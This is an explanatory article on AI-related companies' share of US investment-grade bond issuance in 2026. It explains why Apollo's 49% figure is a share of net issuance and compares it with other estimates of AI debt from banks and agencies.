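# AI-related bonds as nearly half of US investment-grade issuance: the June 2026 figures and what they meant for credit markets

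## What was reported in June 2026, and the terms needed to read it

Companies that build and rent out artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed heavily in 2026 to pay for data centers and computer chips, and they raised much of the money by selling bonds. Two figures for this borrowing were widely reported in early June. One put AI-related companies' share of a large part of the US bond market at nearly half. The other was a dollar total for five technology companies. The two figures come from different sources, cover different borrowers and measure different things.

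The percentage came from The Kobeissi Letter, in a post that a public archive had captured by 1 June 2026. According to the post, AI-related companies had sold about $140 billion of investment-grade (IG) bonds that year, "accounting for 49% of the total IG issuance". Investment-grade bonds are those whose issuers the rating agencies think fairly unlikely to default. AI-related companies also accounted for about $21 billion of high-yield bonds, which are riskier, or 38% of the total, and about $220 billion of venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in return for shares, or 87%. The post added the three together to get about $380 billion, or some 64% of "all capital flows". That description is too broad, because the sum leaves out bank loans, share sales on the stock market and all government borrowing. The sum also combines debt, which a company must pay back, with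 equity, which it need not.

About a week later, Goldfarb (2026) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had issued $159 billion of bonds worldwide since January, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in 2024. The figures came from Dealogic, which tracks securities offerings. People in the market call these five companies hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud and data-center networks. Borrowing kept growing after June. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gave an estimate for the year that covers many more borrowers and kinds of debt.

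The 49% is AI companies' share of net issuance, which is new bonds minus the old bonds that companies paid off over the same months. Their share of all bonds sold was lower, roughly 11% to 20%, depending on who is counting. Both the 49% and the 38% reported for high-yield bonds come from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Batycka's *AI is no longer just an equity story* credits Slok and describes the 38% as a share of "net issuance", but the Kobeissi post doesn't use the word "net".

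### How the two figures traveled

The Kobeissi Letter, which Adam Kobeissi founded in 2015, sells market commentary rather than supplying data as Dealogic does. According to Dearborn Blog's *Adam Kobeissi, From Dearborn to Wall Street's Front Row* (2025), a friendly local profile, subscribers get a weekly letter on stocks, oil, gas, gold, bonds and options, with updates during the trading day, and the publication's X account passed one million followers in 2025. The financial news site Benzinga (2026) often builds stories on its posts and calls it a "market commentator". The posts are short and often report records. In the days around 1 June, they also covered technology's record weight in the stock market, a record two-month jump in the share of call options and the lowest US savings rate since 2022. This doesn't make the bond figures wrong, but readers have to look for who compiled them,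 and the post on the 49% figure doesn't include a source.

The $159 billion figure was circulating before the Journal published it. Another post on the same channel, archived by the same day, cited The Kobeissi Letter (2026) as giving that figure for Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle, omitting Microsoft. It also reported that technology companies accounted for 18% of all corporate debt issued so far in 2026. Followers of the channel could therefore read at about the same time that AI accounted for 49% of bond issuance and the whole technology sector for 18%. The categories differ somewhat (a power company may count as AI-related without being a technology company), but most of the gap arises because the 49% is a share of net issuance, and the word "net" was left out.

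The two June figures appeared in separate posts and articles, and other writers combined the $159 billion with other numbers, sometimes incorrectly. Duprey (2026) correctly calculated that $159 billion was 47% more than the $108 billion of 2025, but then wrote that the Journal considered this a larger share of the economy than the railroad expansion of the 1850s. Goldfarb had made that comparison about the more than $670 billion that four companies expected to spend on data centers and other AI infrastructure during the year. Companies pay for much of this spending from their own profits, so the two sums are not interchangeable.

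*$159B in 5 Months* (2026), an article on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC, contains a subtler error. It gives the same 47% increase but measures it from a 2025 total of $121 billion, which would make the increase only 31%. Quartz (2026) took the $121 billion from a Bank of America report on the five companies' US corporate bonds. Dealogic's total for the same year is $108 billion, and a growth rate is only meaningful when both totals come from the same data provider's series.

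Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) gives a larger total for the same five companies. Using data from S&P Global Market Intelligence, it puts their 2026 fundraising at $255.34 billion, including new shares as well as bonds.

### Bonds, ratings and spreads

A corporate bond is a loan that a company splits into pieces and sells to investors. The company receives the money at once, pays interest on fixed dates (the coupon) and returns the face value on the maturity date, which may be two or forty years away. Until then the holder can sell the bond to someone else, so each bond has a market price that changes from day to day. A bondholder's gains are limited. If Alphabet's data centers turn out to be very profitable, the extra profit goes to shareholders, and bondholders receive only the payments they were promised. They are owed the same payments if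 the data centers earn very little, and will receive them as long as the rest of Alphabet can pay.

Rating agencies, mainly S&P, Moody's and Fitch, publish opinions on how likely that is. Their scales run from AAA (Aaa at Moody's) down to default. The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's), and anything rated below that is called high yield, speculative grade or junk. Many insurers and bond funds have rules that require them to hold only or mostly investment-grade debt, so a borrower that loses its investment-grade rating also loses many potential lenders.

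Agencies sometimes rate the same bond differently, so any count of the investment-grade market needs a rule for which bonds qualify. The ICE BofA US Corporate Index, a widely used list of investment-grade bonds, uses the average of the three agencies' ratings, according to the data site DatasetIQ. It also requires a fixed coupon schedule, more than a year left to maturity and at least $250 million outstanding. An index with different rules would cover a somewhat different set of bonds.

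The hyperscalers are all investment grade, but their ratings vary widely. Late in 2025, Quartz reported ratings between AA- and AAA for Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, at or near the top of the scale, and BBB for Oracle, one step above the lowest investment-grade rating. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, is a high-yield borrower. A figure for "AI debt" can include bonds from all of these companies, even though lending to Microsoft carries a very different risk from lending to CoreWeave.

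A bond's spread reflects how risky investors think it is. The bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding it to maturity, provided the company pays in full. The spread is the difference between that yield and the yield on a US government bond of the same maturity. It compensates investors mainly for the chance of default, and partly for the bond being harder to sell quickly. Traders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

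In September 2025, during a rush of new debt, spreads on bonds from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet widened from around 50 basis points towards 80, Quartz reported from Bank of America data. A 30-basis-point rise can noticeably lower a bond's price. For example, a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 5% coupon might be trading at face value when buyers start to demand 5.3%. The company still pays only $50 a year, so the price has to fall to about $977 for a new buyer to earn the higher return. The holder has then lost 2.3% on paper, close to half a year's interest, even though the company has missed no payment.

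By June 2026, spreads on US corporate bonds overall were near their lowest in decades. Goldfarb reported that ten-year bonds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had spreads below the investment-grade average and that Meta's were slightly above it. Oracle also had an investment-grade rating, but its bonds traded more like the best speculative-grade debt, which means investors wanted a higher spread than its rating alone would suggest.

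### Gross and net issuance

Gross issuance is the face value of all the bonds that companies sell in a period. Net issuance is gross issuance minus the bonds they repay in the same period. A company that sells $12 billion of bonds and uses $10 billion of the proceeds to repay maturing ones has gross issuance of $12 billion and net issuance of $2 billion, which is how much its debt has grown.

For the market as a whole, gross issuance is much larger than net issuance. Apollo's *Growing IG Issuance Will Put Upward Pressure on Rates and Credit Spreads* (2026) reports that ten Wall Street banks forecast gross IG issuance in 2026 at between about $1.6 trillion and $2.25 trillion. A collection of statistics on MEXC (2026), a secondhand source, lists the $2.25 trillion figure alongside net supply of about $1.0 trillion. Those figures imply repayments of about $1.25 trillion, which means that more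 than half of the year's new bonds replace old ones. This is consistent with *Surging issuance reflects confidence overcoming uncertainty* (Barnes, 2026), which reported that banks expected companies to refinance more than $1 trillion of debt during the year, much of it from 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were very low.

A sector's share can therefore differ widely between the two measures. Suppose companies sell $100 billion of bonds and repay $60 billion, and AI companies account for $20 billion of the sales and have no bonds falling due. The AI share of gross issuance is 20%. Net issuance for the whole market is $40 billion, so the AI share of that is 50%. If the other companies repay $80 billion instead, net issuance falls to $20 billion and the AI share rises to 100%, although AI companies have borrowed the same amount. With still higher repayments, it would exceed 100%. A sector's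 share of net issuance depends on other companies' repayments as well as its own borrowing, so companies new to the bond market, with few old bonds to repay, will have a larger share of net issuance than of gross.

Gross issuance measures how much debt the arranging banks have to sell. Net issuance is closer to the extra money that investors as a group have to find, since someone whose old bond has just matured can put that cash into a new one. Net is arguably the better measure of whether AI borrowing strains the market, and the only problem with the Kobeissi post is that readers could not tell which measure it used. Eufinger and Sakasai, writing for the business school IESE, specify theirs, putting AI-related debt at roughly 30% of "net new" investment-grade supply in US dollars.

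### Flow, stock and the size of the market

Issuance, whether gross or net, is a flow, meaning an amount over a period, while the bonds outstanding on a given day are a stock. AI-related bonds can therefore be half of issuance but only a small part of the bonds outstanding. Headlines about AI's share of "the bond market" often don't make clear which of the two they refer to.

Sources give different figures for the stock of US investment-grade bonds. The Information cited about $8 trillion for bonds that companies have registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, and an estimate of roughly $3.5 trillion for investment-grade bonds under Rule 144A. That rule lets issuers sell to large institutions without registering, and it matters for AI because a joint venture between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl used it in October 2025 to raise $27 billion for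 a data center in Louisiana. Reuters' *DoubleLine wary of AI funding wave* (2025), a story about high-grade debt, puts the US corporate bond market at $9 trillion. *US Corporate Bonds Statistics* (2026), from the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, gives the broadest total, $12.1 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, which includes high-yield bonds. The five hyperscalers' $159 billion equals about 2% of even the $8 trillion figure, and some of it is in other currencies and so belongs to other markets.

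SIFMA's figures also show that the amount of bonds outstanding responds slowly to new issuance. US companies sold almost $1.9 trillion of bonds from January through August 2026, nearly 30% more than in the same months of 2025. But the amount outstanding in the second quarter was only 4.2%, or about half a trillion dollars, higher than a year before.

By October 2025, outstanding AI-related debt had already reached $1.2 trillion, or 14% of the high-grade market, according to figures from the asset manager M&G Investments cited by Quartz. Those numbers imply a market of about $8.6 trillion. If AI-related companies then added the $140 billion in the Kobeissi post, and that was 49% of the total, other companies added slightly more. Together, these additions would raise AI's share of the market from 14% to about 15%, even though AI made up half of the market's growth over those five months. This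 estimate is rough because it skips the last weeks of 2025 and assumes that both sources count the same companies, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

The asset manager Payden & Rygel argued in *IG issuance as a share of US nonfinancial corporate debt* (2026) that the wave of new bonds was less alarming than it looked. The year's expected gross issuance of $1.8 trillion is a record in dollars but only 12% of outstanding corporate debt, about the same proportion as in 2012 to 2017. The comparison over time is fair, because a larger economy carries more debt and has more of it to renew. But the percentage is low partly because the denominator, about $15 trillion, includes far more than investment-grade bonds. Against the investment-grade market of $8 trillion to $9 trillion, the same issuance would be 20% or more. A total for all borrowers also doesn't show how much of the new debt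 comes from a handful of companies making the same bet.

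## Where the 49% figure came from and what it measures

Torsten Slok published the 49% figure on 18 May 2026 in the Daily Spark, his short column for Apollo. An accompanying chart showed AI-related companies' share of the money raised so far that year in each of three markets: investment-grade bonds, high-yield bonds and venture capital. According to Batycka, the chart put AI companies' share of *net* investment-grade issuance at 49%. Slok himself wrote more loosely that AI "now accounts for nearly half of all IG issuance".

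Apollo's chart included the word "net", but its summary had already dropped it before anyone outside the firm repeated the figure. In *AI Is Penetrating Every Corner of Financial Markets (Apollo)*, Kostov pasted the summary sentence into a members' forum of CFA UK, a professional body for people who work in investment. Batycka's article opens with the same claim and mentions net issuance only when describing the chart.

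### Apollo's chart and the Kobeissi post

Later in May, the slide deck *The impact of AI on the economy and financial markets* (Slok, 2026) reused the chart with the axis label "YTD net issuance ($B)", meaning year to date. The slide lists Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan, Bloomberg, the start-up database Crunchbase and Apollo's own analysts as sources. It does not list the companies that Apollo counts as AI-related or give a closing date for the data. It also does not specify which other borrowers the total includes, which makes the 49% hard to interpret.

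The Kobeissi Letter posted its version, which uses Apollo's numbers, no more than two weeks after Slok's column and called the 49% a share of "the total IG issuance". Slok's paper for a June talk to the European Central Bank, *AI and Financial Stability* (2026), gave the dollar amounts for each market and described them as net issuance. Its three AI amounts are the same as those in the Kobeissi post.

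| Market, 2026 to date | AI-related ($bn) | Other ($bn) | Total ($bn) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | 140 | 146 | 286 | 49% |
| High-yield bonds | 21 | 34 | 55 | 38% |
| Venture capital | 220 | 33 | 253 | 87% |
| Sum | 381 | 213 | 594 | 64% |

The bottom row adds up the other three and reproduces the post's final figure, 64% of "all capital flows". Those flows total $594 billion. By comparison, Joyce, Kendal and Sun (2026), in *Mobilizing Scale Capital to Finance the AI Supercycle*, a presentation from the Japanese bank MUFG, counted $2.4 trillion of bonds and loans and $321 billion of share sales in 2026 up to June.

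The 64% also combines gross and net figures. The two bond figures are net of repayments, while the $253 billion of venture capital is in effect gross, because start-ups don't repay venture investors on a fixed date and so there is little to subtract. If the investment-grade row counted all bonds sold, about $1 trillion by the end of May, the AI share of the total would fall from 64% to below 30%.

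Apollo has a commercial interest in how investors see the bond market because it sells private credit, which is loans that funds and insurers make directly to borrowers instead of buying publicly traded bonds. Apollo Academy (2026), its teaching site for financial advisers, offers classes on private credit. In the paper for the central bank, Slok argued that many private data-center loans are safer than they look, because they often come with guarantees from large technology companies and give the lender a claim on land and chips that holders of ordinary hyperscaler bonds don't have. He also argued that regulators should scrutinize public markets at least as much as private ones. A chart showing that AI accounts for nearly half of public bond issuance fits that argument. Apollo's commercial interest makes the missing list of companies more of a problem, though it is no reason to doubt the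 arithmetic, and banks and asset managers routinely use net issuance too.

### Checking the total against bond sales

A reader of the Kobeissi post alone could have worked out that the 49% was not a share of all bonds sold. If $140 billion were 49% of the total, the total would be about $286 billion (140 ÷ 0.49), but companies had sold far more investment-grade bonds than that. MUFG (2026) counted $658 billion of US dollar sales in the first quarter alone, a record for a first quarter. Sales in January and February came to $416 billion, so the market had passed $286 billion well before the end of February.

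By the time of the post, sales were close to $1 trillion. The best source is ING's *US Dollar Credit Supply* (2026), published on 3 June. From January through May, ING counted $563 billion of investment-grade dollar bonds from non-financial companies and $453 billion from banks, insurers and other financial companies, a total of $1,016 billion. Other counts are similar. Ariyasena (2026) wrote in *Credit calm masks a trillion-dollar AI issuance wave* that dollar sales passed $1 trillion in June, and BNY counted $1.219 trillion for the first half of the year in *IG issuance shatters record as investors focus on quality* (2026). In 2025, sales did not reach $1 trillion until 21 July, which MUFG (2025) still called the fastest pace of any year except 2020.

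So the total behind the 49% is less than a third of what companies had sold. Repayments can explain such a gap, and the slide's axis label shows that Apollo subtracted them.

### The two formulas

The two shares have these formulas:

gross share = AI sales ÷ all sales

net share = (AI sales − AI repayments) ÷ (all sales − all repayments)

The same borrowing can be 14% of gross issuance and 49% of net issuance. Suppose, for example, that companies sell $1,000 billion of bonds and repay $714 billion, so net issuance is $286 billion. AI companies sell $140 billion of those bonds and repay almost nothing. Their share of gross issuance is 140 ÷ 1,000, or 14%, and their share of net issuance is about 140 ÷ 286, or 49%.

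The formulas can also be combined into one that shows where the difference comes from. Call the repayments of any group of companies, divided by its sales, its repayment rate. Then:

net share = gross share × (1 − AI repayment rate) ÷ (1 − market repayment rate)

In the example, the market's repayment rate is 71.4% and the AI companies' rate is zero, so their net share is about 3.5 times their gross share (1 ÷ 0.286). A sector's net share is higher than its gross share whenever its repayments are smaller, relative to its new borrowing, than the market's. If the AI companies had repaid $30 billion, with everything else unchanged, their net share would be 38% instead of 49%, while their gross share would still be 14%.

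New borrowers score high on a net measure because they have few old bonds to replace. The large technology companies are in this position because they were among the lightest borrowers in the investment-grade market until 2024, as Eufinger and Sakasai (2026) point out in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*. The effect will fade as the bonds of 2025 and 2026 mature and AI companies begin to refinance them, but this will take a while because most of the hyperscalers' new bonds run for five years or longer.

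ING's figures show how shares of gross and net issuance can differ, although for a broader group than AI companies. Technology, media and telecom companies sold $219 billion of dollar bonds from January through May, or 39% of all sales by non-financial companies. They repaid $61 billion, or 28% of what they sold, compared with 48% for non-financial companies as a whole. Their share of net issuance was therefore higher, at 53%. Consumer companies sold $36 billion, or 6% of gross sales, but repaid $45 billion, so their net issuance was negative.

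In January 2026, technology, media and telecom companies borrowed $21.6 billion more than they repaid. Net borrowing by all non-financial companies, including these, was only $16.8 billion, because the others repaid more than they borrowed. The sector's share of net issuance that month was therefore about 129%. The calculation is correct, but the result can't be read as a part of a whole.

Total net issuance is negative over some periods. Non-financial companies repaid more dollar bonds than they sold in each month from April through July 2025, so a sector that added debt in those months would have had a meaningless negative share. Annual totals are steadier but still vary a lot. ING puts net issuance by non-financial companies at $79 billion in 2022 and $378 billion in 2025. An industry that added $40 billion of debt would have accounted for about half of the total in 2022 and about a tenth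 in 2025.

### Which borrowers are in Apollo's total

In the example, repayments had to be $714 billion for the two shares to be consistent. ING counted only $489 billion in repayments from January through May, which leaves net issuance of $527 billion, nearly twice the $286 billion in Apollo's data. The difference in dates doesn't explain the gap, since net issuance by ING's count had already reached $428 billion at the end of April, before Slok's column appeared.

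ING's figures for non-financial companies alone are a much better match. Those companies' net issuance was $246 billion by the end of April and $295 billion by the end of May, and Apollo's $286 billion falls between the two. Apollo may have left banks, insurers and other financial companies out of its investment-grade total. Analysts often do this because financial companies borrow for different reasons, but Slok doesn't mention it in his slides or his paper.

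If Apollo left them out, the 49% differs from the simple share of bond sales in two ways. The table below divides the same $140 billion by each of ING's four totals for January through May.

| AI companies' $140bn as a share of | Gross issuance | Net issuance |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 14% of $1,016bn | 27% of $527bn |
| Non-financial companies only | 25% of $563bn | 47% of $295bn |

Leaving out financial companies raises the share from 14% to 25%, and subtracting repayments raises it again to 47%, close to Apollo's figure. The table is approximate. Apollo's $140 billion dates from mid-May at the latest, so AI companies may have sold more by the end of the month. The $140 billion is also net of repayments, so if those companies repaid some old bonds, their gross sales were larger and the gross shares of 14% and 25% are slightly too low.

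Another possible explanation is that Apollo's data providers count more repayments than ING does. Bank of America's estimates suggest that such differences are large. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Record supply meets disciplined buyers* (2026) cites the bank's August forecast of $750 billion of net issuance for full-year 2026, 43% more than in 2025. That implies about $524 billion for 2025, whereas ING's figures for financial and non-financial companies add up to $652 billion. Spread evenly over the year, $750 billion would come to roughly $280 billion by mid-May, which is also close to Apollo's total. If this explanation is right, Apollo's total includes financial companies, and AI did account for about half of the whole market's net issuance.

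The second explanation has a weakness. Bond sales were unusually heavy in the first months of the year, so repayments would have had to be very heavy too for net issuance to be only $286 billion by mid-May. The $286 billion figure closely matches ING's non-financial total, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, but only Apollo could confirm which is right.

Forecasts for 2026 show how much less certain net issuance is than gross. In late 2025 JPMorgan expected companies to sell $1.81 trillion of high-grade bonds in 2026 and repay just over $1 trillion, leaving $802 billion, according to Oninvest's *AI boom will lead to record bond offering in 2026* (2025). Bank of America later forecast higher sales of $2.1 trillion but lower net issuance, which implies repayments of $1.35 trillion. Apollo's president, Jim Zelter, said in May that net investment-grade borrowing would exceed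 $1 trillion. Bond sales are visible on the day they happen, but repayments are harder to count because companies can pay off bonds early and analysts must decide how to treat bonds that lose their investment-grade rating. Because net issuance is the difference between two large numbers, a modest disagreement about repayments becomes a proportionally much larger one about the net total and any share of it.

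Apollo's net share for AI is much higher than Goldman Sachs' share of supply in high-yield bonds as well as investment-grade ones. Goldman's *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026) puts AI at about 18% of the year's investment-grade supply and about the same share of high-yield supply. Apollo's net shares are 49% and 38%, respectively. Goldman's figures run to a later date and its list of companies may differ, but Apollo credits Goldman as one of the sources for its chart.

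### What each share is useful for

If a fund had bought the same small fraction of every investment-grade bond sold in the first five months of 2026, about 14% of its purchases would have been AI-related, based on Apollo's figure for AI borrowing and ING's figure for sales. This gross share is the right measure for such a fund.

The net share suits Slok's argument better. He says in his paper that the hyperscalers' bonds, along with large government deficits, add to the supply investors have to absorb and so help push up interest rates.

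Net issuance still doesn't measure how much interest-rate risk investors have to absorb, because it ignores maturities. Suppose a carmaker repays $1 billion of maturing bonds and a technology company sells $1 billion of forty-year bonds. Net issuance is zero, but investors have exchanged bonds with almost no interest-rate risk for bonds whose prices will fall sharply if rates rise. By ING's count, non-financial companies sold $151 billion of bonds with maturities of 17 years or more from January through May, over a quarter of their total issuance.

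After charting the 49%, Slok draws a conclusion about what investors already own. He writes that AI is "now everywhere in equity and fixed income portfolios" and that "the new 60/40 is AI versus non-AI", a reference to the traditional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. He has direct evidence for stocks, since the ten largest companies make up 39% of the S&P 500 and most of them are closely tied to AI. His evidence for bonds is the 49%, which covers only a few months of new debt. Eufinger and Sakasai estimate that AI-related debt makes up about 15% of the whole US investment-grade market.

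### The 30% estimate for 2025

In December 2025, the Swiss asset manager Vontobel's review *The AI boom, opportunities in energy, and Swiss bond rally* (2025) put AI-related investment at about 30% of that year's total net issuance in the dollar investment-grade market. Christian Hantel, who runs corporate bonds at the firm, repeated the estimate in Portfolio Adviser's *AI debt issuance is ‘transforming’ the corporate bond market*. At the end of October, the Financial Times had reported a share of more than a quarter, according to Oninvest. The share could plausibly have risen over the last two months of the year, because the hyperscalers sold about $90 billion of their $109 billion of 2025 bonds in the final four months.

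Reports of this estimate also left out the word "net". Semafor's *Corporate debt issuance nears record highs on AI investment* (2025) reported that companies had sold $1.7 trillion of bonds in 2025 and that 30% of that, or $510 billion, was related to AI. JPMorgan's forecast implies that net issuance for the entire market was only about $520 billion in 2025, so AI companies would have accounted for nearly all of it. Thairath Online, a Thai news site, attributed the 30% to Goldman Sachs and described it as the share of all investment-grade issuance tied to the hyperscalers' AI investments. Goldman's own figure for AI's share of 2025 supply is about 7%.

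Thirty percent of $520 billion in net issuance is about $156 billion for the year, or $13 billion a month. Apollo's $140 billion covers at most four and a half months of 2026, so it amounts to at least $31 billion a month. The pace of AI companies' net borrowing therefore more than doubled if the two estimates cover similar companies, which they may not. *Gaining an Active Edge in Investment Grade Credit* (Farquhar and Wang, 2026) includes a Goldman Sachs chart of net supply in which "AI-related" means companies in a technology, media and telecom basket that Goldman put together. Apollo may have used that basket, a different list or a mixture.

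It is less clear that AI's share of net issuance rose from 30% to 49%. Vontobel's estimate is for total net issuance, which normally includes banks. If Apollo left banks out, the comparable figure for 2026 is the 27% in the table above, or up to 33% if the $140 billion dates from the end of April, and the share barely changed. Eufinger and Sakasai still put it at roughly 30% at the end of June 2026, which supports this reading unless they were repeating the previous year's estimate. If Apollo's total does include banks, the share rose by more than half in a few months.

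The AI share could have held steady even if AI-related borrowing rose a lot, because other companies also added more debt. By ING's count, net issuance by all companies rose from $298 billion in January through May 2025 to $527 billion in the same months of 2026. Banks and other financial companies accounted for about $71 billion of that increase.

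## What counts as an AI-related bond, and how other counts compare

AI debt has no official label, so anyone estimating its share of bond issuance has to choose a list of companies, add up the bonds they sold and compare the total with sales in a larger market. For 2026, the resulting shares run from about 10% to nearly 40%. They differ mainly because the counts cover different companies and markets, and much less because they end on different dates.

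### Which companies count

The shortest list of AI-related issuers in common use, which the asset manager Vanguard uses, contains only the five hyperscalers. According to Vanguard data published in September in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*, the five companies sold $132 billion of bonds through 31 July 2026, or 11% of US investment-grade supply. Only four of them were borrowing. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists bonds from every major hyperscaler except Microsoft, so 2026 totals should be the same with or without Microsoft.

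Vanguard's yearly figures also show that these companies borrowed heavily before the AI boom. They sold $47.9 billion of bonds in 2022, or 6% of supply, the same share as in 2025. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so the rush to build data centers for chatbots can't explain that borrowing. The share then fell to 2% in 2023 and 2024. The hyperscalers' share has therefore risen more than fivefold since 2024 but has not quite doubled since 2022.

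BNY adds SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, to the hyperscalers. There is a case for including SpaceX because it combined with the AI developer xAI in February 2026, but a count by company has to include all of its bonds or none of them. Benzinga's *Big Tech's $182 Billion AI Debt Spree* (2026) covers six companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX and the chip maker Nvidia. It quotes the $182 billion count without naming its source.

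The OECD (2026) counts nine hyperscalers and found that they raised $122 billion from bond markets in 2025. That is $14 billion more than Dealogic's worldwide total for the usual five, so extending the list to more hyperscalers made little difference that year. The nine accounted for nearly half of all bonds sold by technology companies worldwide. That share covers a different year and a much smaller market than the 49% in the Kobeissi post.

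Totals grow much more when they include companies that power and equip data centers. In October 2025, JPMorgan identified 75 companies in technology, utilities and capital goods as closely tied to AI, according to The Common Sense's *AI Companies Overtake Banks as Biggest Borrowers in High-Grade Bond Market* (2025). The list included Oracle, Apple and Duke Energy, an electric utility that supplies millions of homes. JPMorgan put these companies' debt at $1.2 trillion, or 14% of the high-grade market, which matches M&G's figure for outstanding AI-related debt.

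By the same analysis, AI-linked companies already made up 11.5% of that market in 2020. Most of the 14% therefore reflects how much large technology companies and utilities normally borrow, and the boom had added only about 2.5 percentage points. JPMorgan also found that AI had overtaken US banks, which made up 11.7%, as the market's largest segment. The lead was 2.3 points, or roughly $200 billion of bonds, and banks might well have been ahead if utilities had not been counted as AI-linked.

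The US Federal Reserve uses its own category, "advanced computing". Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the Fed put outstanding public debt in this category at more than $1.1 trillion in the autumn of 2026. That is less than JPMorgan's total from a year earlier, even though companies had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars for AI in between, so the Fed's category must leave out much of the older debt that JPMorgan includes.

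Two counts can differ even when they cover the same companies and the same year. Bank of America's $121 billion for the five hyperscalers in 2025 is about $28 billion more than Vanguard's $93.3 billion. Nearly all of the gap may come from the $27 billion of bonds for Meta's Louisiana data center, if Bank of America counted them as Meta's and Vanguard didn't, but this is a guess based on the size of the numbers. The two firms probably differ on something else too, because International Finance reports Bank of America's average for 2020 to 2024 as $28 billion a year, below Vanguard's $35 billion.

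### Which market the bonds are compared with

The AI-related share of issuance depends partly on whether bank bonds are included in the total. According to BNY, the hyperscalers and SpaceX sold $162 billion of dollar bonds in the first half of 2026, or 13.3% of the $1,219 billion of dollar investment-grade bonds sold. Banks sold $378 billion of that total, and excluding them raises the share to 19%.

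The hyperscalers and SpaceX also sold $57 billion of bonds in other currencies, which brings their total to $219 billion. Dividing that total by dollar sales gives 18%, which overstates their share of the dollar market because the total includes euro and yen bonds.

Damien Hill, who co-manages a BNY bond fund, gave a higher estimate than BNY's own count of 13.3%. *Do bond markets have an AI spending problem?* (Hawker, 2026) quotes him as putting the hyperscalers at "probably 15-20%" of US investment-grade issuance for the year to date. The article appeared on 19 June, less than two weeks before the end of the period BNY counted. Hill may have left out banks or included foreign-currency bonds, or he may have been giving a rough figure in conversation.

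The Fed's share is higher still, at about 31% of issuance in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. It is a share of investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies only, which excludes banks, insurers and other lenders. By ING's count, non-financial companies sold 55% of dollar investment-grade bonds from January through May. If that proportion held through October, the Fed's 31% would equal about 17% of all investment-grade issuance, close to Goldman Sachs' 18%. The different denominators would then explain much of the apparent disagreement between the Fed and the banks.

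Lichtenberg gives the 31% alongside another Fed figure, more than $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing by October, but the two cover different kinds of debt. If $680 billion were 31% of a market, that market would be about $2.2 trillion, roughly twice what non-financial companies were on course to sell by then. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Fed's report, the $680 billion also includes structured credit, which turns pools of loans or leases into securities, and project finance, where the lender relies on the income from a single project. Investment-grade technology companies issued most of the total.

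The share is lower when measured against worldwide issuance. The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026) reports estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that hyperscalers accounted for about 0.5% of global investment-grade corporate issuance in 2024 and nearly 10% in 2026. The article is a secondhand account that its publisher produced with AI assistance, so its figures need checking. Dealogic counted $17 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2024. If that was 0.5% of the market, companies worldwide sold about $3.4 trillion of investment-grade bonds that year, or $1.7 trillion in an average half-year. Increasing the half-year figure by 30%, the growth rate BNY found for the dollar market, gives about $2.2 trillion for the first half of 2026. BNY's $219 billion is about 10% of that, so the IMF's estimate is plausible, at least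 for the first half.

The highest share comes from counting only bonds with long maturities. In August, *The AI Buildout Is Expanding the Role of Private IG* (Slok, 2026) put AI-related issuance at nearly 40% of "longer-duration" investment-grade supply. As with the 49%, Slok did not list the companies, and he gave no cutoff in years. One would expect a high figure if long bonds make up a larger part of what AI companies sell than of what other companies sell. Suppose AI companies sell 15% of all bonds, and half of their bonds are long-dated, compared with 13% of other companies' bonds. For every $100 of bonds sold, AI companies then sell $7.50 of long ones and other companies sell about $11, so the AI share of long bonds is about 40%.

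This number is more useful than the share of the whole market to a life insurer or pension fund that buys mainly long bonds. It also suits Apollo's case for private credit. In the same post, Slok estimates that AI companies could support more than $2 trillion of additional investment-grade debt, and that public markets may be able to absorb less than half of it by 2030. He expects more than $1 trillion of the financing to move to private lending.

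### The 2026 shares side by side

The table below covers issuance in 2026. A dash means the source gives a share without a dollar amount, and "about" marks a denominator calculated from the other two numbers.

| Source | Borrowers | Their sales ($bn) | Compared with | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culled Criterion, citing the IMF | Hyperscalers | – | Global IG corporate bonds | 2026, in an October report | Nearly 10% |
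| Vanguard | Five hyperscalers | 132 | US IG bonds (about $1,200bn) | To 31 July | 11% |
| BNY | Hyperscalers and SpaceX | 162 | Dollar IG bonds ($1,219bn) | To 30 June | 13.3% |
| Benzinga | Four hyperscalers, Nvidia and SpaceX | 182 | US corporate bonds (about $1,210bn) | To mid-July | About 15% |
| Hawker, quoting Hill | Hyperscalers | – | US IG bonds | To mid-June | 15–20% |
| Lichtenberg, citing the Fed | Advanced computing | – | Non-financial IG bonds | To October | About 31% |
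| iCapital | Technology, communications, power and related companies | 1,100 | Global non-financial bonds ($3,300bn) | To 31 July | 33% |
| Slok | AI-related companies | – | Longer-duration IG bonds | To mid-August | Nearly 40% |

Vanguard's 11%, BNY's 13.3% and Benzinga's 15% have nearly the same denominator, and dates explain little of the difference between them. Vanguard's count runs a month longer than BNY's, which could only add to its total, yet that total is $30 billion lower. Vanguard's exclusion of SpaceX is the obvious explanation for most of that gap. Nvidia probably accounts for much of the further $20 billion in Benzinga's figure, although some may come from bonds sold in early July.

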